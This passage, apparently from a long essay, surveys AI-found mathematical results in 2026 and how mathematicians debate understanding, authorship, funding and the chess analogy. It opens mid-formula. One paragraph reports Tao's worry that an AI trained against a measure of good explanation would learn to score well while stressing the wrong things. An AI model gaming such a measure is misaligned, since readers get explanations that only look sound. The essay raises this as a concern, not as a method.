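F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 at every point. This is easy to see at the origin, because the map there is approximately (z, y, 2x), which doubles volumes and reverses orientation. Elsewhere, one has to expand the determinant and check that every term except −2 cancels. Computer algebra does this instantly, and it can be done by hand because the expression depends only on xy and x²z.

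The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (0, 0, −1/4) this is immediate. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, which gives

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Reversing the signs of x and y leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, so the result is the same. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and every higher dimension. It is still open in two dimensions.

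A reader who has followed those lines knows that the conjecture is false but not where the formula came from. Three polynomials of degree seven have 360 coefficients together, and the determinant could have had more than 1,300 coefficients that all needed to vanish. Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. On 21 July, the day after the announcement, he published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Others had already explained the map geometrically, and he wanted an account with little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

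Tao's account starts with polynomials in two variables, s and t. Multiplying a linear expression L by a quadratic Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. A counterexample needs different inputs to give the same output in this way. But as long as L is not also a factor of Q, a slight change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly, and one can still tell which of them was L. Tao also has to fix the scale, since doubling L and halving Q leaves the cubic unchanged. He does this with one equation, which also rules out a shared factor.

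The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional set. Tao keeps only those whose cubic has 1 as the coefficient of s²t, which leaves three dimensions. He shows that polynomial formulas match the points of this curved-looking set one-to-one with those of ordinary space, with coordinates x, y and z. The linear factor becomes xs + (1 + xy)t, which is why 1 + xy appears throughout the printed map. The map's three outputs are the cubic's other coefficients, two of them doubled.

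With this in hand the three colliding points stop being mysterious. Their common image stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

The points collide because a cubic has three factors. Putting the points into xs + (1 + xy)t gives those factors as t, s − t/2 and −(s + t/2), the last with its sign reversed.

Tao can verify that the three-dimensional set is equivalent to ordinary space, but he still has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a different explanation. They found simple properties that account for which products of x, y and z appear in the formula, but left its coefficients as an open problem. Even so, people understood this result remarkably fast, partly because the counterexample is three lines long.

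### Unit distances and matrices

For the unit distance conjecture, people had a whole proof to understand. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others, which gives about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid until points that were √65 apart are one unit apart gives more. Since 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², each point away from the edge is then one unit from 16 others, and there are about 8n pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

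OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that do, with a gain that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The proof uses deep tools from algebraic number theory. That subject includes the Gaussian integers, which explain why 65 has two representations, so experts were already familiar with the field. Several of them published remarks alongside the proof. Thomas Bloom described AI as helping mathematicians explore a cathedral they had been building for centuries. Soon afterwards Will Sawin published a refinement that gives an explicit figure for the improvement. This is good evidence that he understood the argument, because he did something with it that the original proof had not. Panidapu, a student who heard Tao's Stanford talk, cites this case as one in which people filled in what the machine's proof had left out.

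The matrix multiplication result is harder to judge. Multiplying two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers, by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications of half-size matrices instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, for which doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.76. In November it proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

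According to a later post by Andreas Maier, outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method. Re-proving a result usually shows more understanding than successfully checking its proof, because it requires rebuilding the argument instead of just following it. But researchers can now use AI too, and people could learn little from a re-proof that came mostly from another model. The lower bound, which surprised people more, appeared only on 24 November, so they have had much less time to learn from it.

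### Seventeen million lines

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all its zeros, apart from some easily described ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Almost nobody thought it was false, so the proof was valuable mainly for what people might learn from it.

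*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Volunteers certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the day after the release. They had compared Alpöge's theorem with the definition already in Lean's public library and run several independent checkers, two of which have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

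Mathematicians have barely begun to understand the proof. Alpöge released four pages of explanation and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had also drafted a version in ordinary prose, but he didn't publish it because it was more than 250,000 pages long, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

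People do know the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online reading aid, divides the proof into 14 components and sums it up as one hard estimate followed by two steps that experts understand well. The estimate is an upper limit on a certain sum over primes, valid across long stretches of numbers. A nontrivial zero to the right of the critical line would violate that limit, so there are none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either, and they all lie on it.

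The estimate is the difficult part. It rests on very long chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on a simplification and an exposition by two other people. She uses the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but she does not derive the arithmetic bound at the centre of the proof.

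Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Mathematicians are clearly interested, but to meet Tao's standard, a speaker would have to take questions on the hard estimate as well as the outline.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the archive isn't a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and gain insight from. They are right that mathematicians wanted more than the archive gives them. But their definition has the odd consequence that the same files would become a proof on the day somebody understood them. It seems better to accept that Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis and that people don't yet understand why it is true.

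The four results suggest that how easily mathematicians can understand a proof depends more on its length than on the fame of the problem. Tao took a day to understand a three-line counterexample. The unit distance proof was much harder, but experts could read it, and one soon improved on it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the four problems, is by far the least understood, although specialists have had only two weeks to study it.

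### Does AI do the digesting?

AI already helps people understand these results. Tao used a chatbot to talk through the Jacobian counterexample and confirm some of his calculations. Alberto, who looked at the exchange, reports that it ran to thousands of words. A language model also labelled 746 directories in the Riemann archive to help readers of *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files. A second program on the page guesses which field of mathematics each file belongs to, and its guesses match the language model's labels only about half the time.

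AI can also write good explanations of mathematics that people already understand. Claude Fable 5.2 built Dunn's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive guide, at the request of a researcher at Yale. The guide clearly explains that a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over primes because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Leonhard Euler discovered this equality in the eighteenth century, and textbooks have explained it ever since, but none explains the new estimate.

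When someone at Stanford asked Tao whether developers could train AI to digest proofs, he said no. They would need a measure of good explanation to train against, and the AI would learn to score well on it. The AI might then produce papers that look like explanations but stress the wrong things. Kinnear and Inglis's students could admire Cantor's proof without understanding it, so this danger is real.

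However, he was objecting to one way of training, and he did so before any of the July results. Alberto goes further, arguing that AI can never do this job by definition because a human has to do the understanding. This confuses explaining with understanding. People could learn from a machine's explanation as they do from a book, and we could test whether they had by asking a reader of the explanation to give the talk.

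For now a common arrangement is that AI systems find the argument and people are responsible for the explanation. Anthropic has tried leaving both to AI. Its *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's account of two of its own research runs, and no person wrote or edited any of the text. Lean can check a proof but not whether such an account stresses the right things. A note in a separate paper on the zeta function, which has Claude as its author, credits Claude with the argument and its verification. Two people, one of them Alpöge, studied the result, placed it in context and "take responsibility for its communication". Alpöge has taken on the same job for the Riemann hypothesis and plans a full write-up and talks.

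## 2026: what mathematicians say is worth doing now

At the International Congress in Philadelphia in July 2026, Terence Tao used his public lecture to ask mathematicians what they were trying to achieve. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, whether or not they believe it or like it. He lists goals such as solving problems, building theories, training students and making things of lasting beauty. These used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, and other people then took up the technique, taught it and wrote the textbooks. Mathematicians could reward the person who solved the problem and expect the rest to follow.

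Tao thinks AI will separate the goals of solving problems, training students and writing textbooks, because a company can achieve the first without the others. Similarly, Baker (2026) argues in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that people can no longer assume, as they used to, that whoever can prove important theorems can also think like a mathematician and train others to do so. Mathematicians therefore have to say which goals they care about most, and they disagree.

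### Theorems and the ideas behind them

David Bessis, who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, argues from his own papers that proving theorems was never the main thing. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that the hard part of one of his best results, which he calls Theorem 0.5, was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. The exact statement was easy to find. The preliminaries were also easy, since they mostly meant replacing the axioms in a dozen or so older papers with slightly more general ones. Once they are in place, the proof takes a few pages.

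Other mathematicians later used those definitions in a 700-page book. Bessis used one of them to solve a classical problem, which made his reputation. He calls the version of himself who solved it "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" who wrote the definitions. Under the profession's unwritten rules, he says, definitions earn no credit and explaining counts against you. He contrasts "official math", the system of axioms and theorems, with "secret math", the intuitions and mental habits that let people make sense of it. He fears that the public knows only official math, and so might think mathematics is finished when machines take it over.

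Jeremy Avigad also thinks the theorem is often the least important part of the work. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he describes how the student Sidharth Hariharan and his colleagues worked for almost two years on a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. In February the company Math Inc., which had been working in secret, finished it with an AI agent. Avigad calls the finished formalisation, on its own, close to worthless, because nobody had doubted the theorem. Hariharan's team had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. The company has since promised to help them improve the code.

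By August, Avigad was unhappy with how the Congress had discussed AI. He disliked the suggestion that mathematicians could only look for something meaningful in what was left once machines had taken over proving. Avigad (2026) argues in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that mathematicians are no more competing with AI than a driver is with a car, and should ask what they want to use it for. He values understanding partly because it helps people think about science and engineering, which he sees as much of the appeal of mathematics. He thinks the subject will lose much of its legitimacy if engineers come to rely on AI without using mathematics to understand what they are doing. He had already warned in a 2025 essay, summarised in Skuse's *The Mathematician's Essay*, that relying on oracular answers would mean giving up control over practical decisions.

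### Something people do

In September, Tarik Aougab wrote *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026), a guide for graduate students that starts from a different idea of what mathematics is. He first considers the view that the purpose of mathematics is to produce truths. On that view, he says, society should divide its money for mathematics among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce.

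He thinks that mathematics is a human practice that grew up alongside speaking, dancing and making music. People did it because it gave them joy and helped them understand their surroundings and one another, without ever formally deciding that it was worth doing. He argues that machines therefore can't do all of mathematics, just as they can't do all the speaking or dancing. But he accepts that it could become almost impossible for a person to gain expert knowledge of the subject. He wants to protect people's time and opportunity to think about mathematics, and he could accept the end of the profession if something like a basic income gave them that time.

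Aougab then imagines a student asking what happens if AI also becomes better at interpreting and explaining. He replies that people talking to one another is, by definition, something a machine can't do better than people. He doesn't object to someone using AI to understand a piece of mathematics and then explaining it to others, but he advises continuing to learn in the old ways too. He can't remember ever needing to solve a differential equation exactly in his research, but practising it helped him develop, and nobody stopped teaching integration when software became able to do it.

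Michael Harris is more suspicious of the word "understanding". He writes in Boston Review that earning a living by playing doesn't sound serious, so mathematicians look for a more respectable name for what they seek, and often choose "understanding". If he is right, some talk of understanding is really about enjoyment. That would not weaken Aougab's argument, since nobody can enjoy something on another person's behalf either.

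### Judging and choosing

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Po-Shen Loh (2026) argues for human expertise from the axiom that people should help humanity flourish. He observes that no species has ever been vastly more capable than another and still left the weaker one in charge of its own future. People therefore can't count on much more capable machines to look after their interests, and have to keep the decisions in their own hands. He thinks any industry that accepts the axiom will end up with more work than people to do it, and that the shortage will force AI to slow down.

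The prediction about jobs depends on companies accepting the axiom, and a company that rejects it could carry on. The argument about control is stronger. In mathematics, it means some people need to understand machine-proved results well enough to decide what to do with them.

Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, expects people to go on choosing the questions and inventing the concepts. His main example in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is the theory of equations. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory changed algebra and is still used throughout mathematics. Klainerman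 would happily let machines do more of the work of settling such questions, because he most enjoys finding concepts that unify what he already knows.

### The case for refusing

Max Weinreich wants mathematicians to stop using AI altogether. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) opens with an experiment in which Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system called Danus the problem from a research paper Cheng had finished but not yet released. Danus solved it and wrote an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's.

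Weinreich argues that mathematicians care more about solving problems than about having the solutions. They invite one another to speak about whatever they proved last, however minor, and often avoid competing over the most important problems. The profession values a paper because it shows that its author has practised mathematics and come to understand some piece of it completely. Writing the paper is also essential to that understanding, he says, because people understand best what they have written up themselves. A paper by a machine doesn't show that anyone has practised or understood mathematics, and it takes away somebody's chance to understand the result.

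Weinreich is no more hopeful about people explaining what machines have proved, which he compares to an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once, taking White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. The novice is certain to score one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws, but has only passed the grandmasters' moves back and forth. Weinreich says that even Tao, in his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, was reporting thoughts that an AI had generated.

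Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to give more weight to their papers. A more original proposal would replace authorship with co-ownership. Anyone could claim a share of a work, even years after publication, by showing the understanding now expected of its author. Journals would check the claims, which would be slow because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can take a graduate course. Lazić (2026) also refuses to use AI, for the simpler reason that he thinks giving up any skill diminishes what it means to be human.

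*Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, expresses doubt that anyone who cares about applying mathematics can ignore what AI discovers, and asks whether an "AI-free" paper could cite a result that used AI. For example, number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. If AI proved the hypothesis, someone who wanted nothing to do with AI would have to decide whether to keep treating it as unproved.

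Mathematicians have feared the end of their subject before. Avigad quotes a 1964 letter in which Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, compared the new abstract style to a pig let loose in a beautiful garden and feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century. It survived, though in a form he would probably have disliked. Weinreich has a different fear, that people will stop doing mathematics.

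### Who has signed what

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September, more than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. It grew out of about 150 emails that Weinreich had received about his essay, and it had about 700 members later that month. On 11 September a group of Fields medallists published a declaration describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and the mathematical community. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives the number of medallists as 25. By late September, 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration.

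The Leiden Declaration recommends standards for proof, authorship and human oversight. It had more than 4,000 signatories by 19 September, according to Loh. A committee of the International Mathematical Union officially supports it, the University of Edinburgh reports. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, in Columbia News, includes an interview that lists "furthering human insight" among the values behind the declaration.

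The Fields medallists' declaration therefore had about eleven endorsements for every member of the association. But people can support both, and joining an organisation takes more commitment than signing a page. The medallists also objected to how the companies behave, which someone can do while using AI every day. Hardly anyone seems to have asked mathematicians directly. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) reports a survey in which most of the 31 respondents preferred ways of working that didn't fully automate mathematics. The survey was small, drew on the formal proof community, and predates the July results. These figures show that many mathematicians want people to stay involved, but they don't explain why.

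### What if machines explain better too?

Most of these positions assume that people can still do something that machines do badly. Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal at the Congress, doubts that machines will stay bad at it. According to Klainerman, he ended his lecture there by predicting that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would produce conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He has acted on this view. Weinreich reports that he stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't promise them a career in research, and then announced that he was taking leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

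Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible because it demoralises young people. He argues that developers train machines towards a measurable goal, and asks what the measure would be for discovering algebra or calculus. This is a real difficulty for present methods, but a weak basis for predicting what machines will never do, since in 2026 they did several things that mathematicians had expected to remain out of reach. A post on Windows on Theory warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing explanations or building theories is likely to be disappointed.

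Tsimerman once asked his doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, how well a machine would have to perform before Sarnak took it seriously. Gamburd describes a test that Sarnak has since proposed. A program would have to settle a famous conjecture of Ramanujan's given only its statement, with no human theories or data. Sarnak expects the program to fail, because he thinks such theorems depend on the theories that people built to understand them. If it succeeded, people would know that important statements were true without knowing why. The test would show whether machines can do mathematics without human concepts, but not whether they can invent their own concepts after learning ours.

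At the Congress, in a discussion published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked whether mathematics would still be fun if machines could solve problems, ask interesting questions and explain mathematics better than any person. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, doubted the premise. He thinks that AI can improve at anything for which developers have enough examples, but that mathematicians train students for situations unlike any they have seen. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer-winning novel within three years.

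Akshay Venkatesh accepted the premise for the sake of argument. He said that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people so much better than he was that he knew he would never catch up, and he was happy to spend his life on the subject anyway. That is a good answer for anyone who minds no longer being the best. But his fellow students left him plenty of unsolved problems, and a machine of the kind Strogatz described might not leave mathematicians as many. Like Lee Sedol, a mathematician could cope with stronger rivals and still miss the chance to find something first.

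Some people have already given up on research as a human activity. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes the doctoral student Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote in July that he had been "screaming internally for days". It also quotes Logan Graves, who thinks mathematicians will become like priests and later like monks. That order makes sense if machines learn to explain after they learn to prove. Mathematicians could interpret mathematics for other people, as priests interpret religion, until machines did it better, and could still practise alone after that, as monks do.

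### A product and a state of mind

Much of this disagreement comes from using "understanding" to mean two things. One is a public product, such as a clear explanation, a good definition or a textbook, which people can copy, sell and keep in a library. The other is the state of a person who sees why something is true, which Gamburd describes as an event in a single human mind. A teacher, a book or a machine can help someone reach that state, but nobody can reach it for them.

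If understanding means the public product, Tsimerman may well be right, and several of his opponents have a problem. Bessis's definitions are a public product, and the people who wrote the 700-page book could have used them no matter who had thought of them. The same is true of the theory that Galois created and the unifying concepts that Klainerman hopes to find. Arguing that mathematicians' real work was always to produce ideas rather than theorems protects them only until machines can produce those ideas too.

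If understanding is a state of a person, Tsimerman's prediction could come true in full without affecting it. Bessis's secret math would survive, because it consists of what goes on in people's heads. Aougab's claim that machines can't do mathematics for us would also survive, but it establishes less than he suggests. Conversations between people require people by definition, but they may not be about anything difficult, and the participants may not understand much by the end.

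Weinreich also cares about what individuals understand, and his co-ownership scheme would measure that. But his ban doesn't follow from that concern. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich says that in the week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, people used techniques from the disproof to settle a different question, the sum-product problem. They understood more because a machine's result had been published. Tao, too, can understand the Jacobian counterexample even if a chatbot supplied some of the thoughts, just as students understand things that their teachers thought of first. The novice in the chess trick is different because they couldn't explain any of the moves.

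Whether people understand a mathematical result needn't depend on whether AI was used. Two pieces of work on the Navier–Stokes equations both involved AI, but only one came with people who could explain it. In August Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made progress on the problem with AI assistance, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. OpenAI's September proof had 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and soon after it appeared Gamburd could find nobody who said they had read it all.

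In Loh's argument, people need to understand for themselves so that they can keep control. Someone who decides what to do with a machine's result after reading only the machine's summary has to trust the machine. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce the need for trust by checking that a theorem is true, but they can't determine whether acting on it is wise. The argument applies to the people who make such decisions and those who advise them, so it gives someone like a retired engineer no reason to learn number theory.

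Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians publish papers mainly to help one another understand, and that they measure the subject's progress by how much more a shared public machine can prove after learning from a new paper. Mathematicians might then start writing for the machine, which is the danger Tao warned of, but the scheme would separate whether a theorem is true from whether people understand it.

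### Reading and struggling

Even if nobody can understand a theorem for you, you may not have to struggle with it. You have to understand it yourself, but reading a clear explanation would be enough if it gave you that understanding.

The usual proof that no fraction equals √2 starts by supposing that some fraction p/q, in lowest terms, does. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even and p must be even too. Writing p = 2r gives q² = 2r², so q is also even, which contradicts p/q being in lowest terms. Most readers can follow this in a minute and feel that they understand it.

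The usual proof that √2 is irrational can't work for 4, because √4 is 2. It fails at the step from "n divides p²" to "n divides p", since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The proof works for 6. It fails for 12, which divides 6² but not 6, even though √12 is also irrational. Someone who has tried these cases will see that the proof needs a number with no repeated prime factor. They could have read this instead, but they would still have to try a new case to find out whether they had understood it.

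Research students traditionally learn in much the same way. Vakil said at the Congress that an adviser would give a student a theorem that held in one situation and ask for a proof in a slightly different one. AI can now do many of these exercises. Kontorovich replied that their main purpose had always been for the student to change something, see what broke and so learn why the original theorem held, rather than to produce a new theorem.

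Teachers have some evidence that skipping this stage does harm. Kontorovich said that test marks now tend to form two peaks. Students who ask AI about things that confuse them do well, and students who have it do their homework fail. Moradifam (2026) suggests in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that this happens because people mistake a fluent solution they have seen for an idea they possess. The evidence is informal, and keener students may choose the better way to use AI. But the students who did well also used AI, so AI use alone can't explain why the others failed.

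Explanations can be too polished. Tao remembers struggling with Jean Bourgain's papers, and still has a page from 1991 covered with his frustrated notes. In time he came to see how Bourgain thought and looked forward to reading him. He says that authors who find a step difficult usually leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. An AI system that removes these signs can produce a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. This weakens the case for leaving all explanation to machines, although a machine might learn to mark the hard places too.

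Weinreich goes too far when he calls writing irreplaceable, because mathematicians understand a great deal that they never wrote up. Understanding still seems to require some kind of attempt, though not necessarily at something new. The astrophysicist Janna Levin, who co-hosted the discussion at the Congress, once had to work out a black hole solution of Einstein's equations that others had found long before. She could have looked it up, but she called working it out a great moment in her life.

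None of this shows why anyone should attempt hard mathematics when easier mathematics is available. Strogatz dislikes the usual answer, that it trains the mind, because people also play football for the beauty of the game. A better reason is that some hard ideas explain a lot. Galois's theory takes months to learn, but it accounts for every polynomial equation at once, so it would score far higher in Hurka's system than a list of the equations that people can solve. Difficulty that comes only from length doesn't have this benefit. Klainerman's proof that certain black holes are stable is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows what makes it work.

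People may have good reasons to struggle with a problem and still not do it. Avigad says the colleagues he talks to worry more about this than about their jobs. They became mathematicians because they like getting lost in a problem, and it is hard to stay lost when ChatGPT can give the answer in seconds. Kontorovich tells his students that a forklift is the right machine for loading a lorry and the wrong one for lifting weights at the gym. But it is harder to choose the exercise when AI is always available. Vakil admitted that when he learns a new subject he now sometimes takes an AI's summary instead of struggling with the paper for days as he once would have, and compared himself to an undergraduate the night before homework is due.

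## Will mathematics fare as chess did?

Mathematicians who want to keep struggling with problems need somebody to pay for their time. Many of them take comfort from chess, which has prospered in the decades since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Baker, for instance, expects mathematicians to carry on for the same reason people still play chess.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has played club chess since 1980, doubts that mathematics will fare as chess did. In his August 2026 essay he argues that chess survived because the people who play and watch it care that the players are human. Amateurs would gain nothing by letting an engine choose their moves, and fans want to see how Hikaru Nakamura reacts when Carlsen unexpectedly gives up a pawn. But society pays for mathematics mainly because engineers, scientists and economists use it. People who cross a bridge want it to stay up and don't much care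 whether a person or a machine did the mathematics behind it. If machines produce better mathematics more cheaply, he sees little reason for society to pay people to do it.

His argument could fail if chess survived for other reasons, if people pay mathematicians for something besides usable theorems, or if machines stay worse than people at part of the job.

### What engines took from players

Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, studied 271 hours of commentary on world championship matches and Candidates tournaments between 2013 and 2024 to find out whose judgement counts in professional chess. In 2013 the commentators worked without an engine and promised viewers "the human take", although anyone with an engine at home could refute them. From 2014, broadcasts included a bar showing which side was ahead according to the engine, but not the moves it recommended. Commentators now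 usually start from the bar and retract opinions that conflict with it. If they like a move that the engine scores badly, they tend to call it good "practically speaking".

Players also used to argue about how to play, and rival schools taught different principles. These mattered little once grandmasters could no longer improve on an engine's analysis. In 2024 a former challenger for the world title recalled being ready, ten years earlier, to play against a supercomputer with the help of an ordinary laptop and a grandmaster's knowledge. By 2024 the same player was no longer sure of adding anything to a supercomputer's play. According to Anicker, players have lost the part of chess that resembled a science, in which people worked out together what was true about the game.

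Chess players gained a larger audience and new ways to earn money. Some professionals now seem to make more from streaming than from tournaments, and one elite player said at the 2024 Candidates that he wouldn't play if he couldn't make recap videos for his followers. Commentators who are not especially strong players use engine analysis to tell a good story. Chess.com has promoted faster games, in which players make more mistakes and give viewers more drama.

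This mostly supports Häggström, because viewers watch for the people. But it took streaming sites and investors to turn that interest into incomes for players. Players lost the part of chess most like mathematical research, and mathematicians have a much smaller audience to support them.

Häggström names correspondence chess as the one exception to the good health of chess. He thinks engines have killed it in spirit, because nobody can stop players from consulting them at home. Human players weren't enough to save it, because they also needed a contest that engines didn't decide.

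Mathematical research looks more like correspondence chess than tournament chess. People work on a problem privately for months, and nobody can check what help they had. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes a research group that had been stuck on a problem for months. The group showed it to a visitor after everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group an AI-generated proof.

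Mathematicians could compete in supervised contests, as school students do at the olympiads. Wang, in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, thinks the olympiads should continue no matter how well machines do at them. He also points out that they are not a spectator sport and that no contestant could make a living from them.

Anicker doesn't expect most fields to follow chess. He argues that people still let humans play chess because they value the activity itself, but would not accept a worse diagnosis to keep a human radiologist. He adds that a field can resist machines for longer if nobody can measure skill in it precisely. Chess has the Elo rating, so nobody could dispute who was better. In less measurable fields, people can stress what machines do badly and redefine the activity around what humans contribute.

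Success is harder to measure in mathematics than in chess. A proof is right or wrong, and software such as Lean can check it, but no rating exists for a good definition or a clear explanation. Many mathematicians now say that understanding was always the real product of their work, which is roughly the redefinition that Anicker predicts. They may be right, but they would probably say this even if they were wrong.

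### What society is paying for

One answer to the bridge example is that mathematics is also an art and deserves support as poetry and music do. Häggström replies, much as he did in 2014, that its audience is too small. Taxpayers complain about subsidising opera for a minority, and a new proof has an even smaller audience. More people can enjoy Pythagoras' theorem, but he doesn't expect it to attract a mass following or provide salaries for today's mathematicians. He is right that the audience is small, but many governments subsidise opera, so a small audience need not mean no money. He concedes that governments fund mathematics with no obvious use, but believes this funding would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole were not so useful.

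Boaz Barak, in the Windows on Theory post that questioned a ban on AI, points out that the present system of research funding is fairly new. Archimedes advised a king, the Medici supported Galileo, Fermat was a lawyer and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. States began to pay scientists for pure research only with the academies and research universities that appeared from the seventeenth century onwards. This history is a good reason to expect people to go on doing mathematics if funding changes again, but it is little comfort to anyone who needs a salary, since Fermat did his mathematics in his spare time.

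Barak's second point, about education, is harder for Häggström to answer. The engineer who designs the bridge took years of mathematics classes, and Baker says that most universities employ so many mathematicians primarily because so many undergraduates take those classes. Barak expects the need for teaching to last, because people who want to control their own future alongside powerful AI have to be educated.

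Baker argues that people who devote their lives to mathematics teach it best, but a university short of money could still hire lecturers with heavier timetables and stop paying for their research. Demand for teaching therefore protects many jobs but not the research that most mathematicians trained for.

Barak also defends funding research driven by curiosity, because nobody can predict which questions will turn out to be useful. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, and public-key cryptography now depends on it. That alone would justify funding such research by machines as well as people. He adds that useful results can take decades to appear, so for a long time nobody could tell whether a community of machines was doing as well as the human one it replaced. He thinks it would be unwise to remove people before anyone can check. This is a sensible reason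 to keep some mathematicians as insurance, but it doesn't establish how many a government should fund.

Michael Harris rejected the comparison with a championship well before the 2026 results. In his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he writes that the point of mathematics is not to become "world champion at proving theorems", and that what matters is that human beings do it. He quotes the mathematician Stefaan Vaes, who told the Queen of Belgium in 2015 that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it.

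Harris and Häggström can both be right, because Harris is explaining why mathematicians do mathematics and Häggström is asking why other people should pay them. The answer given to the Queen was an honest account of why mathematicians do it, but it does little to help a finance minister justify paying them.

### Fixed moves and new concepts

Asvin G. describes a difference between chess and mathematics that might keep mathematicians ahead of machines for longer than chess players were. The rules of chess fix the legal moves, and training a chess program changes only which of them it examines first, while mathematicians can add new kinds of step. One of his examples is Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once.

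One area had five bridges and each of the others had three. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. All four areas had an odd number, and a walk has only one start and one end, so the walk is impossible.

Asvin G. goes a little too far when he says that nobody could have settled the Königsberg bridge question by trying routes. The order of the bridges and the direction of the first crossing determine the whole walk, so there are at most 7! × 2 = 10,080 candidates, and a patient person could rule them all out. Euler's idea was valuable because it also works for other cities. With 20 bridges there are almost five billion billion candidates, but counting the bridges in each area still takes a minute.

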